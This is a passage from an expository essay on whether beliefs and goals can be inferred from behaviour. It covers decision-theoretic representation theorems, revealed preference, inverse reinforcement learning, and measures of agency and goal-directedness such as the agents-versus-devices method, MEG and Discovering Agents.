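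A limit on memory would explain why the pigeons pecked in regular patterns when the patterns were short, but a fixed taste for variety would not. However, Icard points out that the eight-peck pattern is also harder to discover, so the birds may have lacked the ability to find it as well as the memory to carry it out.

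## How many combinations of belief and goal fit the same choices?

Forgetting, error and a taste for variety can all produce the same random choices. Suppose instead that a system has all the memory it needs, makes no mistakes and always chooses the same way in the same situation. Decision theorists have proved *representation theorems* that seem to recover one set of beliefs and one set of values from such a system's preferences. Under each theorem, if the preferences satisfy certain axioms, a utility can be assigned to each outcome, and in some versions a probability to each state of the world, so that the system always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

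### Three representation theorems

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about lotteries with stated probabilities, which assumes four axioms. The chooser can compare any two lotteries (*completeness*). If they like B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, they like C at least as much as A (*transitivity*). If they rank B between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to them as B (*continuity*). Giving two options the same chance of being replaced by the same third prize does not reverse their preference between the two (*independence*).

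The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the method with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on their utility scale. If Amsterdam is worth 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok is worth 0.75; if Amsterdam is worth 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok is worth 4. Only the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. But the theorem doesn't derive any beliefs, because the lotteries' probabilities are given.

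Some preferences fail these axioms. In a version of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, someone draws one of 100 tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2400 to a lottery that pays nothing on one ticket, $2500 on 33 and $2400 on the other 66. If those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, many of the same people prefer the chance of $2500. The first preference requires

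0.34 × u($2400) > 0.33 × u($2500) + 0.01 × u($0)

and the second requires the opposite, so no utilities fit both.

The statistician Leonard Savage (1954) derived probabilities as well. He started from preferences over *acts*, which assign an outcome to every state of the world. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella assigns "very comfortable stroll" to dry weather and "miserable wet stroll" to rain. Savage defined comparative belief by what a person would rather bet on. If you would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize, you think heads more likely. From his axioms he derived a unique probability function and utilities that are again unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

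The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave up the division into acts, states and outcomes. In his theory, people have preferences among propositions, such as "it rains" or "I take an umbrella", and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem. A proposition's desirability is the average over the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For two incompatible propositions X and Y,

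U(X or Y) = (P(X) × U(X) + P(Y) × U(Y)) ÷ (P(X) + P(Y))

This result leaves more freedom in choosing probabilities and desirabilities than Savage's does. For example, say fine weather and rain each have probability 0.5, with desirabilities 1 and −1. If we multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + U/2, where U is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same number, fine weather has probability 0.75 and desirability 0.67, and rain has probability 0.25 and desirability −2. The averaging formula still holds and the order of preference among all propositions is the same, but the person considers fine weather and rain equally likely only under the first interpretation. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point out that in Bolker's setting two probability functions must be identical if they rank all propositions in the same order of probability. So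 when preferences allow more than one probability function, there are some pairs of propositions for which they don't settle which one the person thinks more likely. Preferences determine a single probability function only if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

| Theorem | Preferences compare | What it derives | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Lotteries with stated probabilities | Utilities | Zero and unit |
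| Savage | Every assignment of outcomes to states | Probabilities and utilities | Zero and unit, if an outcome's utility is the same in every state |
| Jeffrey and Bolker | Propositions | Probabilities and desirabilities | Usually the probabilities too |

### Preferences are not observed behaviour

All three theorems require far more information than a record of someone's actions contains. Even four states and five outcomes give 625 of Savage's acts and 195,000 pairs to compare, and his theorem requires infinitely many states. Some of the acts are also impossible, so nobody could choose or refuse them. An example is the constant act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) proposes a way to avoid relying on constant acts.

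McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour instead, for a reason they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so an observer cannot infer the preferences without knowing the beliefs. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) repeats the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful would probably predict her next meal wrongly.

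Economists have nonetheless worked for decades on deriving preferences from choices alone. Paul Samuelson began this programme, *revealed preference theory*, in 1938, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices. The method works for shoppers partly because, as Beck notes, models of consumer choice usually assume that buyers know everything relevant about what they are buying. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, and that they can refer to subjective states and still test their theories. Defenders of the notion reply that an economist who writes "she prefers X to Y" means only that she would choose X in certain circumstances. Under this definition, preferences are automatically complete, since a person who has to choose always chooses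 something.

Whether choices count as consistent also depends on how the observer describes the options. Thoma gives the example of someone who drinks coffee one day for the taste and tea the next to stay calm for a meeting. Her preference has reversed if the options are "coffee" and "tea", but not if "tea before an important meeting" is a separate option. If the observer can split options after every surprise, they can always make her choices consistent, and the axioms then rule out nothing she might do.

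### Trading probability against utility

Even an observer with a complete list of Savage's preferences cannot separate probability from utility, because expected utility multiplies the two and the preferences depend only on the product. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella on her walk, and we attribute to her even odds of rain and the utilities in the first two rows below. If we change the probability of dry weather to 0.8 and that of rain to 0.2, we can keep the products the same by multiplying every utility in dry weather by 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and every utility in rain by 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5.

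| Probability of dry weather | Option | Utility if dry | Utility if it rains | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No umbrella | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | Umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | No umbrella | 6.25 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | Umbrella | 3.75 | 15 | 6 |

In the first interpretation, she is unsure about the weather. In the second, she is fairly confident that it will stay dry, but comfort matters four times as much to her in rain as in dry weather. Any other option would have the same expected utility in both interpretations, so none of her choices could distinguish them. The same method works for any probabilities above zero, which gives infinitely many interpretations. With *n* states, an observer can choose *n* − 1 of the probabilities freely.

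Watching her learn doesn't distinguish the two interpretations either. Suppose a forecast predicts rain 90% of the time when rain is coming and 30% of the time when it isn't. After a prediction of rain, the probability of dry weather falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the first interpretation and from 0.8 to 0.57 in the second, and she should take the umbrella in both. After a prediction of dry weather, it rises to 0.875 and 0.97, and she should leave the umbrella at home in both. Bayes' rule multiplies the two sets of probabilities by the same factors, so the difference in goals still compensates for the difference in beliefs. The same is possible in a POMDP if its hidden state never changes. Both attributions then satisfy the consistency equation, just as two beliefs about the coin did for one counter.

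Savage's theorem gives a unique probability because it assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. His axioms rule out only some violations of this assumption. One requires the order of outcomes to be the same in every state, so it excludes someone who prefers ice cream to soup on hot days and soup to ice cream on cold ones. Another requires that the size of a prize doesn't affect which event a person would rather bet on. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) shows that dropping this second axiom gives a version of expected utility in which an outcome's value can depend on the state. But the umbrella example satisfies both axioms, because multiplying all utilities in rain by 2.5 leaves their order unchanged and affects large and small prizes equally.

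The axioms therefore neither include nor imply the assumption that would exclude it, which is that equal outcomes have equal utility. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that this assumption has no behavioural content, and that nobody can test whether Savage's probabilities are the person's beliefs.

The assumption that money is worth the same to someone whatever happens is also often false. In a letter to Savage in 1971, the game theorist Robert Aumann described a man whose wife may not survive an operation. Money would mean much less to him without her. Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and $100 would be worth 2 to him if she lived and 1 if she died. He would rather bet on her survival than on her death. Because Savage's method assumes the $100 is worth the same to him either way, it would attribute to him a probability of 2/3 that she lives.

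One could describe the outcome more fully, as "$100 with his wife alive", and give that a fixed utility. But Savage's theorem then requires an act that yields this outcome even in the state where she dies. A fixed utility is a reasonable approximation for small sums of money and events the chooser doesn't care about. It is harder to justify for an unfamiliar system, because the observer doesn't yet know which events the system cares about.

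### Do the probabilities describe real beliefs?

The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a different objection in 2000. He replaced every probability p with 9p + 1, so that beliefs run from 1 to 10 and a probability of 1/2 becomes 5.5. These numbers break the laws of probability, but he also changed how the chooser calculates her totals. She multiplies each number by the outcome's utility, subtracts that utility, and adds up the results. For the walk without an umbrella, this gives 5.5 × 10 − 10 = 45 for dry weather and 0 for rain, nine times the old total of 5. Every other total is also nine times as large, so her preferences don't change. Zynda asked why we should regard the probabilities as her real degrees of belief. He suggested that only what all such representations share is real, such as her thinking one event more likely than another.

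Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that this discards too much. Without magnitudes, it is meaningless to say that someone thinks A is *much* more likely than B, though such differences help explain how long people deliberate and which bets they hesitate over.

They also have a more basic objection to every attempt to infer beliefs and desires from the theorems. A cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank clerk, but it isn't one. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes, after a blow to the head, acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his old preferences. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how, yet he still prefers the actions that keep her safe. The theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, though these would no longer match his beliefs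 and desires.

An extra assumption could close this gap by linking the theorem's numbers to actual states of mind. Meacham and Weisberg think this assumption would fail both as a claim about psychology and as a definition. The psychological claim conflicts with evidence about how people choose. People often violate expected utility theory in Allais's problem, and many will cross town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not on a $2295 computer. A definition avoids this evidence but no longer concerns belief in the ordinary sense. It also makes decision theory useless as advice, since anyone with "beliefs" defined this way already maximises expected utility.

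Realists can reply that the representation is good evidence, though not proof, of a person's actual beliefs and desires. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggest that if someone's preferences fit the pattern of expected utility, the best explanation would seem to be that beliefs and desires of that kind produced them. This argument is stronger against Zynda's alternative than against rescaling utility by state, because people do value some things more in some circumstances.

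*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a more precise reply, which it calls structural realism. Lengths can be measured in metres, or on a scale where the number for two rods joined end to end is the product of their separate numbers rather than the sum. The laws of physics look different on the second scale but describe the same rods. Zynda's 9p + 1 is the same kind of change, because it converts every belief by one formula and the rule for combining beliefs with utilities changes to match.

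The two interpretations of the umbrella are not related in this way. An outcome worth 6 in the first is worth 3.75 in dry weather and 15 in rain in the second, so the new utility cannot be calculated from the old one alone. The interpretations describe different psychologies that produce the same choices. This answers Zynda, but the observer's difficulty remains or gets worse, because there is now a fact about the woman's mind that the observer cannot learn from her choices.

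Interpretivists deny that there is a fact about which combination is correct. The philosopher Patrick Maher, whose view Zynda adopts, holds that probabilities and utilities are a device for interpreting preferences, and that two devices that work equally well are equally correct. Dennett took a similar position on Brown and Jones. One difficulty for this view is that choices aren't the only evidence of what people believe and want. We could ask the woman how likely she thinks rain is, and Beck notes that psychological and neuroscientific evidence may also bear on the question. An interpretivist can count her answer as more behaviour to interpret. For a system that doesn't talk, there may be no such evidence.

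### Inferring a reward when the environment is known

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers a system's reward from its policy or recorded behaviour. McGregor and colleagues point out that its methods usually assume information about the environment. This assumption prevents a change in the system's supposed beliefs from offsetting a change in its reward, but many rewards still fit the same behaviour.

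Suppose a delivery robot at a depot can drive straight home or go to a shop first and then home. Call the rewards for the three trips *d* (depot to home), *s* (depot to shop) and *h* (shop to home), and let the discount factor be 0.9. If the robot goes by the shop, and we assume it chose optimally, all we learn is that

s + 0.9 × h ≥ d

Setting all three rewards to zero satisfies this inequality. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out this solution in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They also showed that, in general, the rewards that fit an optimal policy are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities like this one. To choose among them, they suggested favouring rewards under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, while penalising large rewards. This usually excludes the zero reward, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the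 observer, not the data.

Many of the remaining candidates are not trivial at all. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had shown in 1999 that one can assign any number Φ, called a *potential*, to each state and add

0.9 × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for every move without changing which policies are optimal. This is *potential shaping*. Let the potentials be 2 at the depot, 10 at the shop and 0 at home, where the task ends:

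| Trip | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to home | 5 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |
| Depot to shop | 0 | 0 + 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Shop to home | 8 | 8 + 0 − 10 = −2 |
| Total for the direct route | 5 | 3 |
| Total for the route by the shop | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 7 − 0.9 × 2 = 5.2 |

The shop's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so both totals fall only by 2, the potential at the depot. The shop route is therefore still better by 2.2, but the robot's apparent goal has changed. It seems to want to get home with something from the shop under the original reward, but to like the shop and dislike leaving it under the shaped one.

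In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward leave each kind of evidence unchanged. Less informative evidence fits a larger class of rewards. Suppose we know that the robot makes Boltzmann mistakes at a temperature of 1 and goes by the shop 90% of the time. The inequality then becomes an equation, s + 0.9 × h − d = 2.2, because a gap of 2.2 corresponds to odds of about 9 to 1. Every solution of this equation is a potential shaping of every other, so more data of the same kind could not narrow the class further.

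Another ambiguity arises when an action has a random result. If two results are equally likely, a reward of 1 for either has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for the first and 0 for the second, so behaviour in that environment can't distinguish the two reward functions. If the first result became 90% likely, the expected rewards would be 1 and 1.8, and the best action might differ. Skalse and colleagues therefore judge an ambiguity by what the observer wants to do with the reward. This one is harmless for finding the best policy in the same environment but can cause errors in a new one.

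### When the system may be irrational

These results assume that the observer knows how the system turns rewards into actions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann removed this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They call a system's method of turning a reward into a policy its *planner*. A perfectly rational planner picks the best policy for its reward, and a biased one might be impatient or overconfident. An observer sees only the policy, and for any reward there is some planner that turns it into that policy.

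It is natural to prefer the simplest pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and proved that this cannot rule out three absurd ones:

- a rational planner with a reward for doing exactly what the system does
- a planner that always does the worst thing possible, with the negative of that reward
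- a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero

The proof starts with the simplest pair that fits. If its program is 10,000 bits long, adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward gives a program for the policy that is hardly any longer. Each absurd pair needs only the policy and a few more lines, perhaps 100 bits, so none can be much more complex than the simplest pair. The absurd pairs may well be simpler than the true pair, because the true pair also specifies which of the system's actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is likely for humans, whose biases and values are both complicated.

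They propose adding assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, so that preferences can still be learned. One such assumption is that people who express regret have probably acted against their preferences. No amount of observed behaviour can justify such assumptions by itself, but people make them about each other all the time.

Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried two assumptions of this kind in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. In one, the observer knows the reward for some tasks and can learn the system's biases from its behaviour there. In the other, the observer starts by assuming the system is close to rational. In simulations with artificially biased agents, learning the biases sometimes improved the inferred reward, but errors in the learned planner offset part of the gain.

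The three pairs may also not all be rivals. Minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative, and Sondik's original problem was about costs. By the structural realist's standard, the second pair may just be the first with the sign reversed. The difference matters only to someone who intends to act on the attributed reward, for instance by helping the system get more of it.

Another reply is to look inside the system. The theorem concerns policies, but a device that searches possible routes for the best one differs internally from one that reads its actions from a fixed list. Evidence of a search would count against the third pair, in which the reward plays no part. Identifying the reward would also require an account of which internal quantity the search maximises. Simplicity may still help with other questions, such as whether to describe something as an agent or a device.

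### Several environments and known beliefs

If the observer knows the planner, changing the circumstances can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity. Suppose the delivery robot became less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5. Under the original rewards, the shop route would be worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 and the direct route 5, so the robot should drive straight home. Under the shaped rewards, the shop route would be worth 7 − 0.5 × 2 = 6 and the direct route 3, so it should still go by the shop. Potential shaping guarantees the same best policy only at the discount factor in its formula, here 0.9. In this example, the shop route is best under both sets of rewards at any discount factor above 0.625, but below that the direct route is best under the original rewards.

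Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved a general result of this kind in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for systems whose reward includes a known bonus for randomness. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the policies for two different discount factors, or for two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. But if the reward may also depend on the next state, as in Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor, so changing the roads would never reveal the shaping.

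All this also requires the system to understand each new environment correctly, which the medical system of Bellot and colleagues might not do. McGregor and colleagues know of no method in inverse reinforcement learning that tries to infer beliefs and goal together from a policy alone, and they expect such inference would be computationally infeasible. Their framework permits even more variety than the classical theorems, which leave a choice among fairly simple transformations, because the teleo-environments that specify the same policy can differ greatly in character.

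The umbrella example is easier because only one number is missing. If we knew that comfort mattered equally to the woman in all weather, her choices would determine her probability of rain, given a rich enough set of options. If we knew her probability, her choices would determine how much comfort mattered in each state. An experimenter could try to supply the probability by letting a fair coin control a garden sprinkler and telling her so. Her choices would then show how much she minds getting wet from a sprinkler. To apply the result to rain, the experimenter must assume that she minds both equally, which is again the assumption that utility doesn't depend on the state.

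## What makes one interpretation better than another?

The two accounts of the woman with the umbrella predict the same choices, so her behaviour isn't evidence for one over the other. Other interpretations differ greatly in how much they help an observer. McGregor and colleagues can't rank these interpretations within their framework, but they refer to Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others.

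### Predicting more, or more cheaply

Dennett's criterion compares an interpretation with the mechanistic description it is supposed to improve on. Suppose a delivery robot always takes the shortest way to its depot through a city with 1,000 junctions, each with four exits. A list of its turns needs 2 bits per junction, or 2,000 bits. Naming the depot takes about 10 bits, since 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 places. The observer also needs a program for finding shortest routes, which might take another 500 bits, but the total is still far below 2,000. If a road closes, an observer who knows the goal may also be able to predict the detour, which the list doesn't cover. In a village with ten junctions, the list would take only 20 bits, so naming the goal wouldn't shorten the description.

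By this standard, the "doom" environment and a testing environment both rank low. The "doom" environment permits every action, so it doesn't predict which one the system will take. A testing environment contains the full list of actions, so it can't be shorter than that list.

Orseau and colleagues discuss three of Dennett's examples in these terms. Newtonian physics directly predicts that a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola to be explained. For a thermostat, "heat if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For a computer that plays go, they consider AlphaGo's policy network, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. "It wants to win" is a much shorter description of the network than a mechanical one, which would be mostly a long list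 of apparently arbitrary numbers.

But those four words predict a move only for someone who can already work out good moves. A short description can take a lot of work to use, and a prediction that takes little work can be less accurate. In Dennett's account the observer decides how to weigh brevity, effort and accuracy, so two observers may rank the same interpretations differently without either making a mistake. The criterion also doesn't favor either of two interpretations that are equally short and predict equally well, like the two about the umbrella.

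### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. The observer draws up one list of devices, which are rules that lead directly from what the system has seen and done to its next action, and one list of agents, each of which mostly takes the best action for some reward. Every entry gives the recorded actions a probability. Averaging these probabilities over each list, with a prior weight for each entry, gives D for the devices and G for the agents. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

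P(agent | recorded actions) = G ÷ (G + D)

They tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's action can depend only on its previous action and on what is in the square ahead. Four actions and six kinds of square make 24 situations, and the device mixture has to learn the behaviour in each one separately. If the triangle has been in a situation N times and has taken a certain action n of those times, the mixture predicts that action with probability (n + 1) ÷ (N + 4). In a new situation, every action has probability 1/4.

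The agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon, and a single unknown error rate. For a given goal, if k of the first t moves were optimal, the next one will be optimal with probability (k + 1) ÷ (t + 2). After ten optimal moves in a row, that probability is 11/12, even in a part of the grid the triangle has never visited.

The scores below are the negative natural logarithms of D and G. A lower score is better, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

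| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
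| Headed for magenta, then went to green (agents keep one goal) | 64.49 | 92.14 | 1 trillion to 1 for a device |
| The same path (agents may change goals) | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

(For the path along the walls, the final figure printed in the paper doesn't follow from its own likelihoods. The odds here do.)

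The interpretation of the path from magenta to green depends heavily on the observer's assumptions. The triangle is almost certainly a device if an agent must keep one goal throughout, but almost certainly an agent if agents may change goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. On the random path, a model that gave every action probability 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.63, which is better than either mixture. The odds of 12 to 1 therefore show only that one mixture explains the path less poorly than the other.

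The verdict also depends on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues remark that the wall-following triangle might seem to want to avoid walls, but their list contains only balloons. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor and colleagues object more generally that the method presupposes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents, which they doubt can be told apart in principle. By their theorem about unique optimality, if the list of goals were complete, then for every deterministic device there would be an agent that behaves identically. For every agent whose choices a computer can calculate, there is also a device that behaves identically, namely a program that makes the same calculation. Observing behaviour cannot separate the two members of such a pair, so the verdict depends on their prior weights.

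A standard weighting, due to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, gives a program L bits long the weight 2^−L. If the delivery robot's description as an agent only has to specify its depot, which takes 10 bits, the agent has weight 2^−10. The twin device's description must also include the 500-bit route-finding program, so the device has weight 2^−510. The odds are therefore 2^500 to 1 in favour of an agent before the robot has moved. If the observer also counts the route-finding program in the agent's description, the odds are even.

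Orseau and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. If the weights also penalise long computations, the penalty applies to a device's planning but not to an agent's, so everything may look like an agent. One remedy they suggest is lowering the agents' weights from 2^−L to 2^−2L. For the robot, this would reduce the advantage only from 2^500 to 2^490. They call the result a subjective probability. It is best read as a measure of how much a goal shortens the description for an observer with particular background knowledge, and is much weaker as evidence that agents and devices are two different kinds of thing.

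### Goals against random choice

Another way to measure predictive gain is to leave out the devices and ask how much better a goal predicts than a random guess. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call their version *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It starts with a known utility function. For every level of expected utility that the system could attain, they take the most random policy that attains it. This gives a family of policies that runs from the best possible performance through pure chance to the worst possible. The score uses whichever member of the family predicts the system's actions best:

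MEG = (average log probability of the actions under that policy) − (average log probability under a uniform guess)

If the system makes several decisions, their contributions are added together.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, equally often, and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. For a single choice, the family consists of Boltzmann policies, with β standing for 1 divided by the temperature. The best fit is β = ln 2, which makes the mouse four times as likely to approach the cheese as to avoid it. The average log probability is then

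0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A uniform guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always approached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. Doubling the utilities would change neither score, because the best β would be half as large.

A mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is, scores zero for the goal of getting cheese. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but it gets the cheese no more often than chance, so assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict what it does. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time has a negative β but scores 0.19, the same as a mouse that approaches it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the score a minus sign in such cases.

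If the utility function is unknown, the score is the highest that any function in a chosen class achieves. The class usually contains every function of certain variables. When the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to try: liking cheese, disliking it and being indifferent. But if the variable is the direction of movement, a mouse that always goes right gets the maximum score of 0.69. Every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. Leaving the actions out of the chosen variables excludes the testing environment, but then an observer who also leaves out the system's real target may get a misleadingly low score.

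They also prove that if a system can influence an outcome only through an intermediate one, its score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the final one. Each score here is the highest over all utility functions of that outcome. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait for distant results to find evidence of a goal, but can't tell from the score alone whether the system wants the intermediate outcome for its own sake.

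MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The goal is in the top right corner, a cliff runs along the top row between the start and the goal, and with probability 0.3 wind blows the agent an extra square up. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. In one experiment they enlarged the goal and measured policies that were optimal for it. In the other they varied the error rate of a policy that was usually optimal. To find the best alternative utility function, they trained a small neural network that assigned a utility to each square.

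| Policy | Score for the true reward | Best score found for any utility of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal 1 square long | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal 2 squares long | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal 3 squares long | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal 4 squares long | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Error rate 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Error rate 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Error rate 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Larger goals generally lowered the score for the true reward, because more policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal. The score for the best alternative stayed high. Even with a large goal, the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the true reward does. So the highest-scoring goal is not always the one the policy was optimised for. In the top row, the search also failed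 to find a utility function as good as the true one, which can happen because the method gives only a lower bound and can get stuck.

An error rate of 0.1 reduced the score for the true reward surprisingly far, to 2.4. This is probably because Boltzmann policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while the tested policy was as likely to make an error beside the cliff as anywhere else. The score measures how well the system fits a goal combined with this model of mistakes, so a clumsy system can appear to have no goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares a system's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its measured abilities. A system that can't measure blocks accurately won't build the best tower, but it can still count as fully goal-directed if it performs as well as its abilities allow.

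MacDermott and colleagues list several other limits. Calculating the score requires running other policies in the environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. The calculation may be infeasible for large problems. Two policies that differ only in their first action can also get very different scores if that action leads them to spend their time in different places.

Rajcic and Søgaard add that a score of zero is ambiguous. If the maze has no cheese, every mouse scores zero, so a zero doesn't show that the mouse isn't looking for cheese. They also doubt that the method can handle several agents. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The right response depends on what each mouse thinks about the other, and the calculations quickly become intractable.

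MEG also doesn't compare how well a goal and a mechanism predict the behaviour, which is the comparison Dennett cared about. A thermostat that responds correctly to 95% of readings scores 0.49 out of a possible 0.69 for keeping the room at its setting, even though a description of its switch predicts its behaviour just as well. A high score shows that something acting at random would be unlikely to behave this way, but a simple mechanism may still explain the behaviour.

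### Whether the system would have adapted

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that the agents-and-devices method might count a rock as an agent if it happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because the method considers only what a system actually does. They also point out that a system with very few possible behaviours leaves nothing to compress, as in the village with ten junctions. They propose testing instead whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects, as an agent would. The rock fails this test because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

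They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It chooses left or right, moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time, these numbers swap and left is the better choice. They also swap if the cheese is usually on the left. The experimenter makes one of these changes, gives the mouse repeated trials in which to learn about it, and checks whether its rule for choosing has changed. Moving the cheese in a single trial without the mouse's knowledge would not be a fair test, because the mouse would have no opportunity to adapt.

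Further interventions distinguish the mouse's goals from its means. Suppose the experimenter arranges that the mouse's final square no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means. An outcome counts as a goal if the mouse keeps adjusting to changes in how that outcome comes about even after the experimenter removes all of the outcome's further effects, but stops adjusting once its own choice no longer has any effect.

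Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into an algorithm that varies one part of a causal model at a time while holding the others fixed. They prove that it correctly identifies the decisions and goals in the model under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that only decisions adapt in the way just described. The second of these nearly restates the definition of agency, so the proof is stronger evidence that the algorithm applies the definition correctly than that the definition is right.

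Many systems cannot adapt once they exist. In Levine's example, a thermostat connected to a cooler doesn't change its rule, so by itself it is not an agent under this definition. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same applies to a fixed policy produced by reinforcement learning. It may keep acting as before in an altered world, but training in that world would have produced a different policy. So to find the goal, an experimenter has to intervene on the conditions under which the system was made.

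These interventions provide information that even a complete policy lacks. A policy specifies the thermostat's response to every sequence of readings, but not how the designers would have built it for another purpose or another heater. A desire for a warm room explains why they would have wired it differently to control a cooler, while a goal of doing exactly what it does would not.

However, the test no longer rules out the rock once the creation process is included. A plumber who chose the rock to block the pipe would have picked a larger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together pass the test. Kenton and colleagues accept the general point that simple agents derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But the test then identifies an agent that extends well beyond the object the observer set out to interpret.

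Kenton and colleagues apply the method to a proposal for making content recommenders safe, in which the recommender maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of the actual clicks. Earlier work had suggested that such a recommender would have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the user model is usually built from data about how past users reacted to recommendations. If people's opinions responded differently to what they saw, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the recommender's policy. Under this reading of the proposal, the recommender does influence people in a goal-directed way.

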